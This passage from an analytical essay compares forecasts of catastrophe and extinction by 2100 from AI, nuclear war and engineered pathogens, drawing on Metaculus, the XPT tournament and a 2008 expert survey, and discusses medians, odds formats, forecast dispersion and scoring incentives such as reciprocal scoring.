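
A later breakdown by cause gives some idea of whether the 1.9% could have divided in this way. It comes from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Besiroglu, who had developed the question series and posted under the name Tamay. Besiroglu combined the answers differently, giving more weight to forecasters with a good record on resolved questions. The original table put the probability of near-extinction by 2100 at 1.88% from AI, 0.29% from nuclear war, 0.17% from biotechnology and 0.02%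 from climate change.

The 1% isn't directly comparable with this 0.29%, because the method produced lower numbers throughout. Its weighted forecast for AI was only about a quarter of the 7.3% from 2019. The proportions are more useful. In Tamay's original table, nuclear war made up 60% of the near-extinction risk outside AI. Applying that share to the 1.9% gives 1.15% for nuclear war and 0.67% for biotechnology. The assumed 1% then narrowly passes the test, but the last-step share for nuclear war is 87%. That is higher than the 82% for AI, which is very unlikely to be what the forecaster intended.

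The assumption fails with later proportions. In Tamay's figures for June 2022, nuclear war accounts for 0.06 of the 0.31 percentage points assigned to all causes other than AI, a share of 19%. Part of the difference arises because the original table had no row for "other risks" and no near-extinction figure for nanotechnology. Leaving both out of the 2022 table raises nuclear war's share to 43%. Applying that share to the 1.9% gives nuclear war a near-extinction probability of 0.81%, still below the assumed 1% for extinction.

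So the number is possible given the 2019 totals but hard to defend. Other estimates from the period don't settle whether it is right. Aird's (2020) database of such forecasts lists a median of 1% for human extinction from nuclear wars by 2100 among participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. It also lists Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1%, although that runs to 2120 and covers any existential catastrophe. Ord multiplied a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.005% for a collapse without recovery or the end of all human life within a hundred years.

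Ord and the conference participants also ranked biological risk above nuclear war, while the LessWrong forecaster put nuclear war at two and a half times biological risk. Ord put engineered pandemics at 3%, thirty times his figure for nuclear war, and the conference median for the largest engineered pandemic was 2%.

### Where AI's lead arises

By the forecaster's numbers, AI's last-step share is 1.1 times that of the other causes. The causes differ far more in the previous step, from 10% dead to 95% dead. For AI in 2019, the near-extinction share, N/C, was 7.3 / 9.7, or 75%. The forecaster described a much bigger drop at this step for nuclear and biological risk but gave no numbers. The weighted forecasts show how large that drop could be. Each cell below gives N, then C, then the share.

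| Cause | Original table (2021) | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.88% of 3.99%: 47% | 1.56% of 3.06%: 51% | 3.39% of 6.16%: 55% |
| Nuclear war | 0.29% of 4.18%: 6.9% | 0.06% of 1.87%: 3.2% | 0.06% of 2.86%: 2.1% |
| Biotechnology | 0.17% of 4.18%: 4.1% | 0.07% of 2.21%: 3.2% | 0.07% of 1.52%: 4.6% |

The 2021 column is the most instructive because the three causes were almost equally likely to produce a catastrophe, with AI slightly the least likely. Yet AI's probability of near-extinction was 6.5 times that of nuclear war and 11 times that of biotechnology.

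If 47% of AI catastrophes reach near-extinction and 82% of those end in extinction, then 39% of AI catastrophes end in extinction. For nuclear war, the same calculation gives 6.9% × 74% = 5.1%. The AI figure is about 7.6 times as large, mostly because AI catastrophes are 6.8 times as likely as nuclear ones to reach near-extinction, and only 1.1 times as likely to go from there to extinction.

This result is weaker than it may seem because the first step uses crowd forecasts and the last uses one person's assumptions. A forecaster who thought that survivors of a nuclear war would almost always hold out somewhere would put nuclear war's last-step share far below 74%, and AI's lead at the last step would then be large as well. Self-selection may also matter. Different users answer each question, as commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out, and those who choose to answer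 one about how an AI catastrophe would end may be unusually worried about AI.

The forecaster also treated the causes differently. For AI, the last-step share (82%) is close to the near-extinction share (75%), as one would expect from someone extending a trend. If the last-step share for nuclear war also matched its near-extinction share (6.9%), the extinction probability would fall from 1% to about 0.08%. That is close to Ord's figure, though his covers a broader outcome. The same rule would lower AI's extinction probability only from 6% to 5.5%.

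There is no general reason for successive steps to have equal shares, and two points fit many different trends. AI's probability falls by 2.4 percentage points as the share of people killed rises from 10% to 95%, and extending that decline in a straight line gives 7.2% at 100% dead. Suppose instead that each halving of the number of survivors reduces the probability by the same proportion. Going from 7.2 billion survivors to 400 million takes about four halvings, over which AI's probability falls to 75% of its starting value. Going from 400 million to a single person takes nearly 29 more. At the same rate, AI's probability of causing extinction would be only 14% of its near-extinction probability, or about 1%.

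Both curves pass exactly through the Metaculus forecasts, but their answers differ by a factor of seven. Neither curve describes how an AI might kill people. The forecaster's 6% is closer to the straight line, which implies that an AI that had killed 95% of humanity could usually kill the rest without much difficulty. That may be true, but the 9.7% and 7.3% figures aren't enough to establish it.

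### The same conversion with later forecasts

Metaculus users have since revised their estimates for the step from 10% to 95% dead. Around October 2024, they gave a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more, against 8% for a biological one. C for AI was then 11.1%, so the near-extinction probability was 7.2%, almost the same as in 2019. Multiplying that by the forecaster's last-step share of 82% would have given an extinction probability of 5.9%.

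By September 2025, the 65% had fallen to 30%, with 309 people forecasting on Metaculus. C for AI had changed much less. Multiplying the August 2025 total of 35% by AI's share of 28% gives a C of 9.8%. Taking 30% of that gives a 2.9% chance of near-extinction from AI, and applying the same 82% as before gives a 2.4% chance of extinction. If the biological near-extinction share had stayed at 8%, AI's share would have fallen from eight times the biological share to slightly under four times.

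## What surveys and tournaments imply about each cause

The conversions above relied on one person's guess about the last step, but other forecasters have estimated extinction directly. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the answers of participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. In 2022, the superforecasters and experts in the XPT gave probabilities for both catastrophe and extinction.

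The table compares their shares with those from Metaculus. All forecasts run to 2100. Each cell is the probability of the worse outcome divided by the probability of the milder one, except in the fourth row, where Metaculus users forecast the share directly.

| Forecasters and date | Outcomes compared | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, July 2008 | Extinction / 1 billion dead | 5% / 5% = 100% | 1% / 10% = 10% | 2% / 10% = 20% |
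| The same | Extinction / 1 million dead | 5% / 10% = 50% | 1% / 30% = 3.3% | 2% / 30% = 6.7% |
| Metaculus, weighted by track record, September 2023 | Near-extinction / catastrophe | 3.39% / 6.16% = 55% | 0.06% / 2.86% = 2.1% | 0.07% / 1.52% = 4.6% |
| Metaculus, unweighted, latest values | Near-extinction, given a catastrophe | 30% (September 2025) | 5% (October 2025) | 7% (September 2026) |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 left) / catastrophe | 0.38% / 2.13% = 18% | 0.074% / 4% = 1.9% | 0.01% / 0.8% = 1.25% |
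| XPT experts on each cause, October 2022 | The same | 3% / 12% = 25% | 0.55% / 8% = 6.9% | 1% / 3% = 33% |

Comparing causes within a row is safest, because the thresholds differ between rows. AI's share is 3.6 to 26 times that of nuclear war, depending on the row. It is also well above the share for engineered pathogens in every row except the last, where it is lower.

### The 2008 conference survey

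Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess at the chance that various kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. A billion was about 15% of the world's population at the time, so the billion-death threshold is slightly stricter than the 10% used to define a catastrophe.

The participants gave nuclear war and engineered pandemics the same median probabilities of killing a million people (30%) and a billion people (10%). Their medians for AI were lower, at 10% and 5%. But AI had the highest median for extinction, at 5%, compared with 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war.

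Taken literally, the two 5% medians imply that an AI that killed a billion people would always go on to kill everyone else. It doesn't follow that most participants believed this, because the ratio of two medians may not match any one participant's view.

Molecular nanotechnology, meaning hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom, also had a high share. Participants gave weapons based on it a 10% chance of killing a billion people and a 5% chance of causing extinction, which is a share of 50%. Nanotechnology accidents had the same share, but much lower probabilities (1% and 0.5%). The three highest shares, including AI's, all belonged to technologies that did not yet exist. The shares were 13% for all wars together, 3% for nuclear terrorism and 1% for natural pandemics.

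The nuclear war question covered the total killed in all such wars before 2100, but the pandemic question covered only the single biggest one. Several smaller nuclear wars could therefore add up to a billion deaths, which raises the denominator and lowers nuclear war's share a little. Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the medians, although some people may have left a question blank to mean zero. They advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

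### Metaculus from 2023 to 2026

The weighted Metaculus forecasts of September 2023 are easy to misquote because the text published with them contains totals from earlier versions. Assuming independent causes, the text gives about 17% for catastrophe and 1.9% for near-extinction, but the September 2023 figures combine to 12.2% and 3.65%. The forecast for near-extinction from AI alone was 3.39%, which is more than the text's total for all causes. The 1.9% matches the June 2022 figures, which add up to 1.87%.

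The same text describes nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe. This was narrowly true of the original table, but by September 2023 the forecast probability of a catastrophe from AI was more than twice that from nuclear war and four times that from biotechnology. The text also says AI is at least five times as likely to cause near-extinction as all other risks combined. In the newer figures, it is nearly thirteen times as likely (3.39% against 0.27%).

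Besides the three main causes, "other risks" had a near-extinction share of 8.6% (0.13 / 1.52). Nanotechnology's share was 50% (0.01% / 0.02%), but both figures are rounded, so the unrounded share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

On the unweighted conditional question, the figure for AI fell from 65% to 30% in steps. Metaculus showed 57% in December 2024, with 230 forecasters, and 45% in March 2025, with 241. About a quarter of the 309 forecasters who produced the 30% figure were newcomers, so the fall could be due to them, to people who changed their minds, or to both.

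The forecasters also disagreed widely about AI, with a displayed range of 13% to 86% in March 2025. Even the bottom of that range is higher than the latest figures for the other two causes. On Metaculus, 196 forecasters gave 5% for nuclear war in October 2025, and 166 gave 7% for a biological catastrophe in September 2026. The biological figure has hardly changed from 8% in late 2024.

Multiplying these shares by the latest unscaled values of C gives a near-extinction probability of 2.6% for AI (8.75% × 30%), 0.39% for nuclear war (7.7% × 5%) and 0.56% for engineered organisms (8.05% × 7%). AI accounts for about three-quarters of the sum, compared with 96% in the weighted forecasts of 2023. Some of that difference comes from the weighting, so the two sets of forecasts do not form a single trend.

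These Metaculus questions are the newest forecasts in the table. The 2025 survey of AI-assisted epidemics by Williams, Righetti and colleagues isn't included because its forecasts were for an epidemic causing 100,000 deaths, and it had no question on extinction.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Most concerned smaller or nearer events, such as the number of nuclear warheads in 2030. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, and each team wrote a page with the best argument for its median, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the points still in dispute. The published medians come from the final stage, after participants had seen and tried to change one another's forecasts. Nobody could update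 a forecast after 31 October 2022.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

The institute recruited superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. It found experts through advertisements, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. Only thirty AI experts and thirteen nuclear experts forecast catastrophe from their own subject. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts fourteen biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students. Williams warns against treating the biorisk experts as representative of their field, because the institute deliberately sought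 some people interested in existential risk.

The questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens followed a different procedure. Participants answered them without giving reasons, because the institute's funders worried that discussing how a disease might kill everyone could produce dangerous information. They were asked in one survey before the tournament and another after it. The first had answers from 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts, and the second from 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts. The figures in the table come from the second survey.

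### The superforecasters' shares

Differences across the last row of the table may reflect who made the forecasts as well as the cause, because AI experts forecast AI risk and nuclear experts forecast nuclear war. The superforecasters answered the questions on every cause, and Hadshar gives their medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
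| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |
| Non-anthropogenic hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% | 5.9% |
| All causes, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but five times as likely to cause extinction. Their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction, and fourteen times as likely as one caused by engineered pathogens.

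Non-anthropogenic hazards (those not created by people, such as asteroids) have the second-highest share, at 8.6%. This is well above the share for nuclear weapons, but the extinction probability from these hazards is about one-seventeenth that of nuclear weapons because such catastrophes are so unlikely.

The shares also depend on the deadline. For AI and nuclear weapons, participants gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100.

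| Forecasters and cause | Share by 2030 | Share by 2050 | Share by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 1% | 4.1% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.2% | 0.55% | 1.9% |
| AI experts, AI | 5.7% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear experts, nuclear weapons | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |

All four rows rise, partly because an early deadline excludes more of the extinctions that would follow a catastrophe. This can't easily explain why the superforecasters' share for AI was still only 4.1% by 2050, since that deadline allowed 28 years for events to unfold. They probably expected AI systems late in the century to be more dangerous than earlier ones. The 18% is therefore not their estimate for a catastrophe in the 2030s.

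AI's share also depends on which forecasters are counted. Hadshar reports separate medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' answers. Among those sixteen superforecasters, the medians for AI were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a share of 4.8%. Among the five AI experts, they were 3% and 0.24%, a share of 8%. Both shares are much lower than those of their colleagues. These figures don't by themselves narrow AI's lead, because the same participants' shares for other causes may also have been lower. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were good at this kind of prediction gave lower extinction probabilities for other causes too.

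The comparison between AI and pathogens also needs adjusting because the pathogen figures come from the closing survey, which some participants skipped. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered its questions on AI, the tournament median for extinction from AI was 0.225% rather than 0.38%. Dividing 0.225% by the full group's 2.13% for catastrophe gives a share of about 11%, still more than eight times the 1.25% for engineered pathogens.

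### The biorisk experts

The biorisk experts' forecasts are a counterexample to the claim that an unusually large share of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. They gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing extinction, which implies that 33% of these catastrophes would end in extinction. The AI experts' forecasts imply 25% for AI. Adding natural pathogens, to which the biorisk experts gave a 0.85% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of extinction, lowers the biological share to 26%, still no lower than AI's.

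The gap between 33% and 25% could easily be an accident of using medians, so these figures do not show that an engineered pandemic is more likely than an AI catastrophe to kill everyone. But the claim about AI requires an AI catastrophe to be much more likely to do so than other catastrophes, and the specialists' forecasts support that only in the comparison with nuclear war.

The 33% share depends on the answers of only seven people. The median is the fourth-highest answer, and if that answer on extinction had been 0.5%, the share would have been 17%. Half of the biorisk experts who took the first survey did not take the second. Between the two surveys, the experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens rose slightly, while the superforecasters' median fell by a factor of about ten. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude, so their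 share for engineered pathogens before the tournament was probably several times the final 1.25%.

The two groups agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. In the main tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and biorisk experts gave 10.25%. Dividing the catastrophe medians by these figures suggests that superforecasters expected 20% of such events to go on to kill a tenth of humanity, and experts expected 29%. The groups differed far more on the next step, from a tenth of humanity to extinction, with 1.25% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts.

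The experts' other answers make their 1% harder to interpret. Their median forecast for biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other attackers. The superforecasters expected more such attacks (0.15 by states and 0.038 by others) but gave extinction a probability a hundred times lower. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because the deadlines differ and an engineered pathogen could also escape from a laboratory. But the superforecasters also expected more laboratory escapes that kill more than a thousand people, with a forecast of 0.68 by 2050 against the experts' 0.5.

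Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts for specific routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. In that case, the 1% would include mixed events that some rules count under AI. The counterexample would then be weaker, because the high extinction share for engineered pathogens would come partly from pathogens used by an AI.

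The specialists' medians also conflict with Williams's statement that every group in the XPT considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction. The biorisk experts put extinction from pathogens at 1.01%, nearly twice the 0.55% that nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons.

### What experts and superforecasters disagree about

The gap between a group of experts and the superforecasters can come from either the probability of catastrophe or the extinction share. The next table divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters' figure for each. The second column is the product of the first and third.

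| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 times | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 times | 7.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.75 times | 100 times | 27 times |

On AI, experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen. They roughly agree on how likely one would be to cause extinction, since the AI experts' medians imply a quarter of cases and the superforecasters' a little under a fifth. On nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the groups disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe would be to cause extinction. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* offers a possible reason in the nuclear case: the groups differed more over the effects of nuclear winter than over the chance of a nuclear conflict.

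AI's lead over the other causes therefore depends heavily on whose view of those causes one accepts. AI ranks far above the others on the superforecasters' estimates, but the specialists' estimates place it alongside engineered pathogens, with nuclear war well below both.

Figures for nuclear weapons are available for more groups. The XPT's general experts on existential risk gave 7.24% for catastrophe and 0.7% for extinction, a share of 9.7%. Experts on other subjects gave 8% and 0.19%, a share of 2.4%. Although the two groups' catastrophe forecasts are almost the same, their shares differ by a factor of four. Both shares are lower than either group's share for AI. The highest nuclear share, 20%, came from a parallel survey of 478 college graduates, whose median forecasts were 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction.

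### Why the causes do not add up to the total

The superforecasters' catastrophe medians for the five causes add up to 7.98%, or 88% of the 9.05% they gave for all causes together. Their extinction medians add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. The shortfall is proportionally larger for 2050, where the extinction medians for AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic hazards add up to 0.04%, against a total of 0.3%. There is no separate pathogen figure for 2050, but adding the full 0.012% for 2100 would change the sum little.

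It is hard to believe that the superforecasters attributed all of the missing risk to causes that the questions left out, because they would have had to consider those causes much deadlier than AI. The unlisted causes would have a 1.07% probability of catastrophe and a 0.53% probability of extinction by 2100, so half of their catastrophes would end in extinction. That is almost three times the share for AI catastrophes.

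A likelier explanation is that the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people each put the total risk of extinction at 1%, but each assigns 0.8% to a different cause and 0.1% to each of the other two. The median for every cause is then 0.1%, so the three medians add up to only 0.3%. The gap grows when answers for a single cause range over several orders of magnitude, as they often do for very small probabilities. That may be why the extinction medians fall so much further short of their total than the catastrophe medians do.

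The 2008 conference participants' estimates for individual causes came closer to their overall estimate. Their median extinction probabilities for each cause add up to 16.6%, excluding nuclear wars, which the figure for all wars already includes. Their median for overall extinction was 19%.

AI's share of the extinction risk depends on whether its forecast is divided by the separately forecast total or by the sum over causes. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is 38% of their total but 81% of the sum. The specialists' extinction medians for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens add up to 4.56%, while the experts' total was 6%, so AI's 3% is two-thirds of the sum and half of the total. The same specialists' catastrophe medians add up to 23.85%, more than the experts' total catastrophe forecast of 20%.

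## How far such small probabilities can be trusted

An extinction share is the forecast probability of extinction divided by the forecast probability of catastrophe, so errors in the two can cancel. If someone overstates the probability of extinction by a factor of a and the probability of catastrophe by a factor of c, the share comes out a/c times too high. A pessimist who doubles both probabilities still gets the right share. Such general pessimism probably exists, since the Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. But the probability of extinction is often a hundred times smaller than the probability of catastrophe, and an error that affects only very small probabilities does not cancel.

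### Medians that reverse a ranking

A ratio of medians can misstate a group's extinction share and can also rank two causes in the wrong order. In the table below, three invented forecasters each give estimates for AI and engineered pathogens.

| Forecaster | AI: C | AI: E | AI: E/C | Pathogens: C | Pathogens: E | Pathogens: E/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1% | 50% | 2% | 0.8% | 40% |
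| Second | 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Third | 20% | 4% | 20% | 1% | 0.15% | 15% |
| Median of the column | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 15% |
| Median E / median C | | | 10% | | | 25% |

All three think an AI catastrophe is more likely than a pathogen catastrophe to end in extinction. The medians of their individual shares are in the same order, at 20% for AI and 15% for pathogens. Someone who had only the medians for C and E would calculate 10% for AI and 25% for pathogens, and conclude the opposite.

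The example is contrived. If everyone assigned a cause the same share, the ratio of medians would equal that share exactly, so the error depends on how much people's shares vary. The XPT specialists' figures, 25% for AI and 33% for engineered pathogens, are at least as prone to this error, because each came from a different group.

The solution is to divide each person's E by that person's C and take the median of the results. This requires the individual answers, and it doesn't work for anyone who gave zero for both, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

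### Percentages or odds

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their answers as a "1-in-X" chance. Their median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

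The first of these medians fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, but AI's fraction of the extinction risk rose only from 40% to 50%. This is mildly encouraging for comparisons between causes. It is weaker evidence about extinction shares, because the graduates' catastrophe forecasts fell too, and a share stays the same only if C and E fall by the same factor.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what had caused the drop. One blamed the format, saying that people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another expected the examples of very rare events to matter more. The follow-up changed both at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The second commenter suggested a test that would show some people the rare events as percentages and others odds for everyday events only,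 such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

They also argued about whether the problem extends to the tournament itself. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker among the participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. The first commenter accepted this but pointed out that a gap of six orders of magnitude could shrink a great deal and still be large. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the employee would still be right, but the risk estimates would be very different. The commenter also wondered whether a median of 2% among AI experts might have been 1 in 50,000 if the question had used odds.

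Neither side had results from a test on experts or superforecasters. But if a new format cut the superforecasters' probability of AI extinction a thousandfold and their probability of AI catastrophe only tenfold, the extinction share would drop from 18% to 0.18%.

Public estimates can also vary widely between surveys on the same subject. Spencer Greenberg asked users of Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, about the chance of extinction within 50 years. *The case for reducing existential risk* reports that the median answer was 1 in 10 million in the initial survey and higher in each of three replications, reaching as high as 1 in 100.

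Odds aren't clearly the better format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) says that for probabilities below 1%, expected frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" may be easier to use than percentages with decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because readers may take the larger number for the larger risk. Some of the graduates may have had little feeling for the difference between 1 in 15 thousand and 1 in 15 million. A fixed denominator, such as one million, would avoid that difficulty.

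Answering in percentages may make AI stand out less from other causes than forecasters think it should. Suppose a forecaster never enters anything below 0.01%, because smaller numbers look silly. If she privately gives engineered pathogens a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction, extinction makes up 0.01% of her catastrophe risk from pathogens, but her answers imply 1%. A floor like this raises the lowest shares most, and it leaves her 3% for extinction from AI unchanged.

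Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the XPT's numbers might be too high or too low. In their 2022 proposal for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues had recommended that participants practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

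### Answers that differ by a factor of 400,000

A median also hides how much the forecasters disagree. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) analysed the XPT's individual forecasts, pooling experts and superforecasters. The figures below are its annual risks converted back to totals for 2023 to 2100.

| Extinction by 2100 | AI | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
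| 5th percentile, without zeros | 0.00009% | 0.0007% | 0.001% |
| Median, without zeros | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 95th percentile, without zeros | 37% | 4.0% | 49% |
| Forecasts of exactly zero | 7 of 163 | 10 of 161 | 5 of 157 |

The 95th percentile forecast is nearly 400,000 times the 5th for AI and about 5,600 times the 5th for nuclear war. Nonzero forecasts for AI ranged from one in 100 billion to 92%.

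Some forecasters gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, which is stranger still because it amounts to claiming that no possible evidence could change their minds. Superforecasters, who are known for careful probabilities, entered six of the seven zeros for AI and eight of the ten for nuclear war. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low" and leaves the zeros out. A few zeros barely change a median, but a single one makes a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n answers) equal to zero.

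The choice of average affects the estimated level of risk much more than the ranking of the causes. In Grilo's annual figures for AI, the mean is about 22 times the geometric mean. By either average, AI is roughly six times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and by the median it is ten times as likely. The ranking reverses only among the most optimistic answers. At the 5th percentile, the nuclear figure is seven times the AI figure.

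The XPT's confidence intervals are narrow compared with this spread because they describe uncertainty about the median forecast, not about the risk itself. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only twice the lower end. The interval shrinks as more people answer, and its width depends mainly on how tightly answers cluster near the middle. Eighty-odd people can therefore establish their median forecast fairly precisely even when their individual forecasts differ by many orders of magnitude.

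The biorisk experts don't have even that kind of precision, since only seven of them answered the final survey. If they were a random sample of their field, the field's true median would lie between their lowest and highest answers with a probability of

1 − 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 98.4%

Leaving out the lowest and highest answers reduces this to 87.5%, so the usual 95% interval for the biorisk experts' median covers the whole range of their answers. The experts were also not a random sample.

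### Metaculus against itself

Metaculus users forecast extinction directly on one question, and their forecasts of catastrophes by cause on several others can be combined into a probability of near-extinction. Their direct forecast for extinction by 2100 was 2% in 2020 and 1% in October 2025, and has been as low as 0.3% at other times. In 2019, the forecasts by cause implied a 9.2% chance of near-extinction. In September 2023, they implied 3.65% when weighted by track record.

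Near-extinction and extinction are different events, which is the standard reply to the common claim that this gap proves Metaculus forecasts contradict one another. On one occasion, the direct forecast of extinction was 0.5% and the implied probability of near-extinction was 3.5%. Those figures are consistent for someone who thinks one in seven near-extinctions would lead to extinction.

The reply is logically correct, but it could be used to justify a gap of any size, because it would fail only if the forecast probability of extinction were higher than that of near-extinction. A better test is to work out what the forecasters would have to believe for the reply to hold, and judge whether that is plausible.

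In 2019 and 2020, the direct extinction forecast of 2% and the catastrophe total of 9.2% implied that about 22% of catastrophes would end in extinction (2% / 9.2%). The LessWrong forecaster who converted the same 9.2% into extinction probabilities set the direct forecast aside and assumed 80%, which gave a total of 7.4%.

In late 2025, Metaculus forecasts gave AI a 9.8% chance of causing a catastrophe (C) and a 2.9% chance of causing a near-extinction (N). Extinction from AI can't be more probable than extinction from all causes, which was forecast at 1%. So at most 34% of AI near-extinctions would end in extinction, and at most 10% of AI catastrophes. Both limits assume that AI accounts for the whole 1%. Even so, the 10% limit is well below the XPT shares for AI, which were 18% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts.

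Metaculus users thought an AI catastrophe more than four times as likely as the superforecasters did, so it would be odd if they also expected survivors more often. That view is possible, since an AI might kill nearly everyone as a side effect and not pursue the rest. A more mundane explanation is that different people answered the extinction question and the AI questions. Incentives may also have lowered the direct forecast, because nobody would be left after an extinction to mark a low number wrong. Some Metaculus users have joked about entering low numbers for this reason.

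### Rewarding a forecast about the end of the world

The joke has some mathematics behind it. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a probability of p and reports q. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If everyone is dead, however, nobody can apply the penalty in the first term. That leaves only (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Forecasts of catastrophe suffer much less from this, because a catastrophe can leave up to 7.2 billion people alive to apply the penalty. The bias therefore lowers E more than C and makes extinction shares too small.

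Survival is also weak evidence about who was right. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the experts' 3% probability of AI extinction by 2100 with the superforecasters' 0.4%. These forecasts gave survival a 97% and a 99.6% chance, respectively. Someone who began undecided between the two and was still alive in 2100 should therefore be only 50.7% confident that the superforecasters were right.

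Reciprocal scoring is meant to supply the missing incentive. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows, and the organisers can pay it within days. If the other team's members are careful and trying to find the truth, each forecaster's best guess at their median is his or her own best guess at the truth.

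But forecasters could also win by coordinating on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all enter zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster will always do the serious modelling, and that everyone who does it reaches the same result, then 500 million is the only equilibrium.

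Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or a control group with no accuracy incentive. The reciprocal group was as accurate as the group scored on outcomes, and both beat the control group. Reciprocal scoring also has known weaknesses, such as an incentive to ignore information that the other team lacks. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

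The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is doubtful for extinction. XPT participants argued for months and finished orders of magnitude apart. An expert who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 20% and expects the other team's median to be 0.5% should enter 0.5% to win the prize, so her answer doesn't show her real opinion. Karger and colleagues therefore propose asking forecasters for both their own probability and a prediction of what others will say, though only the prediction can be rewarded quickly. They describe such metrics as a silver standard, to be trusted only as far as they hold up against logic and real outcomes.

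Skill at predicting other participants' forecasts is an ambiguous sign of accuracy about the risks themselves. In the XPT, those who had more of it tended to give lower estimates of every risk. But more than half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low numbers, and someone who shares the majority's view may find it easier to guess. The participants most worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried the others were, but they could have made that mistake whether or not they were right about AI.

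### Who took part

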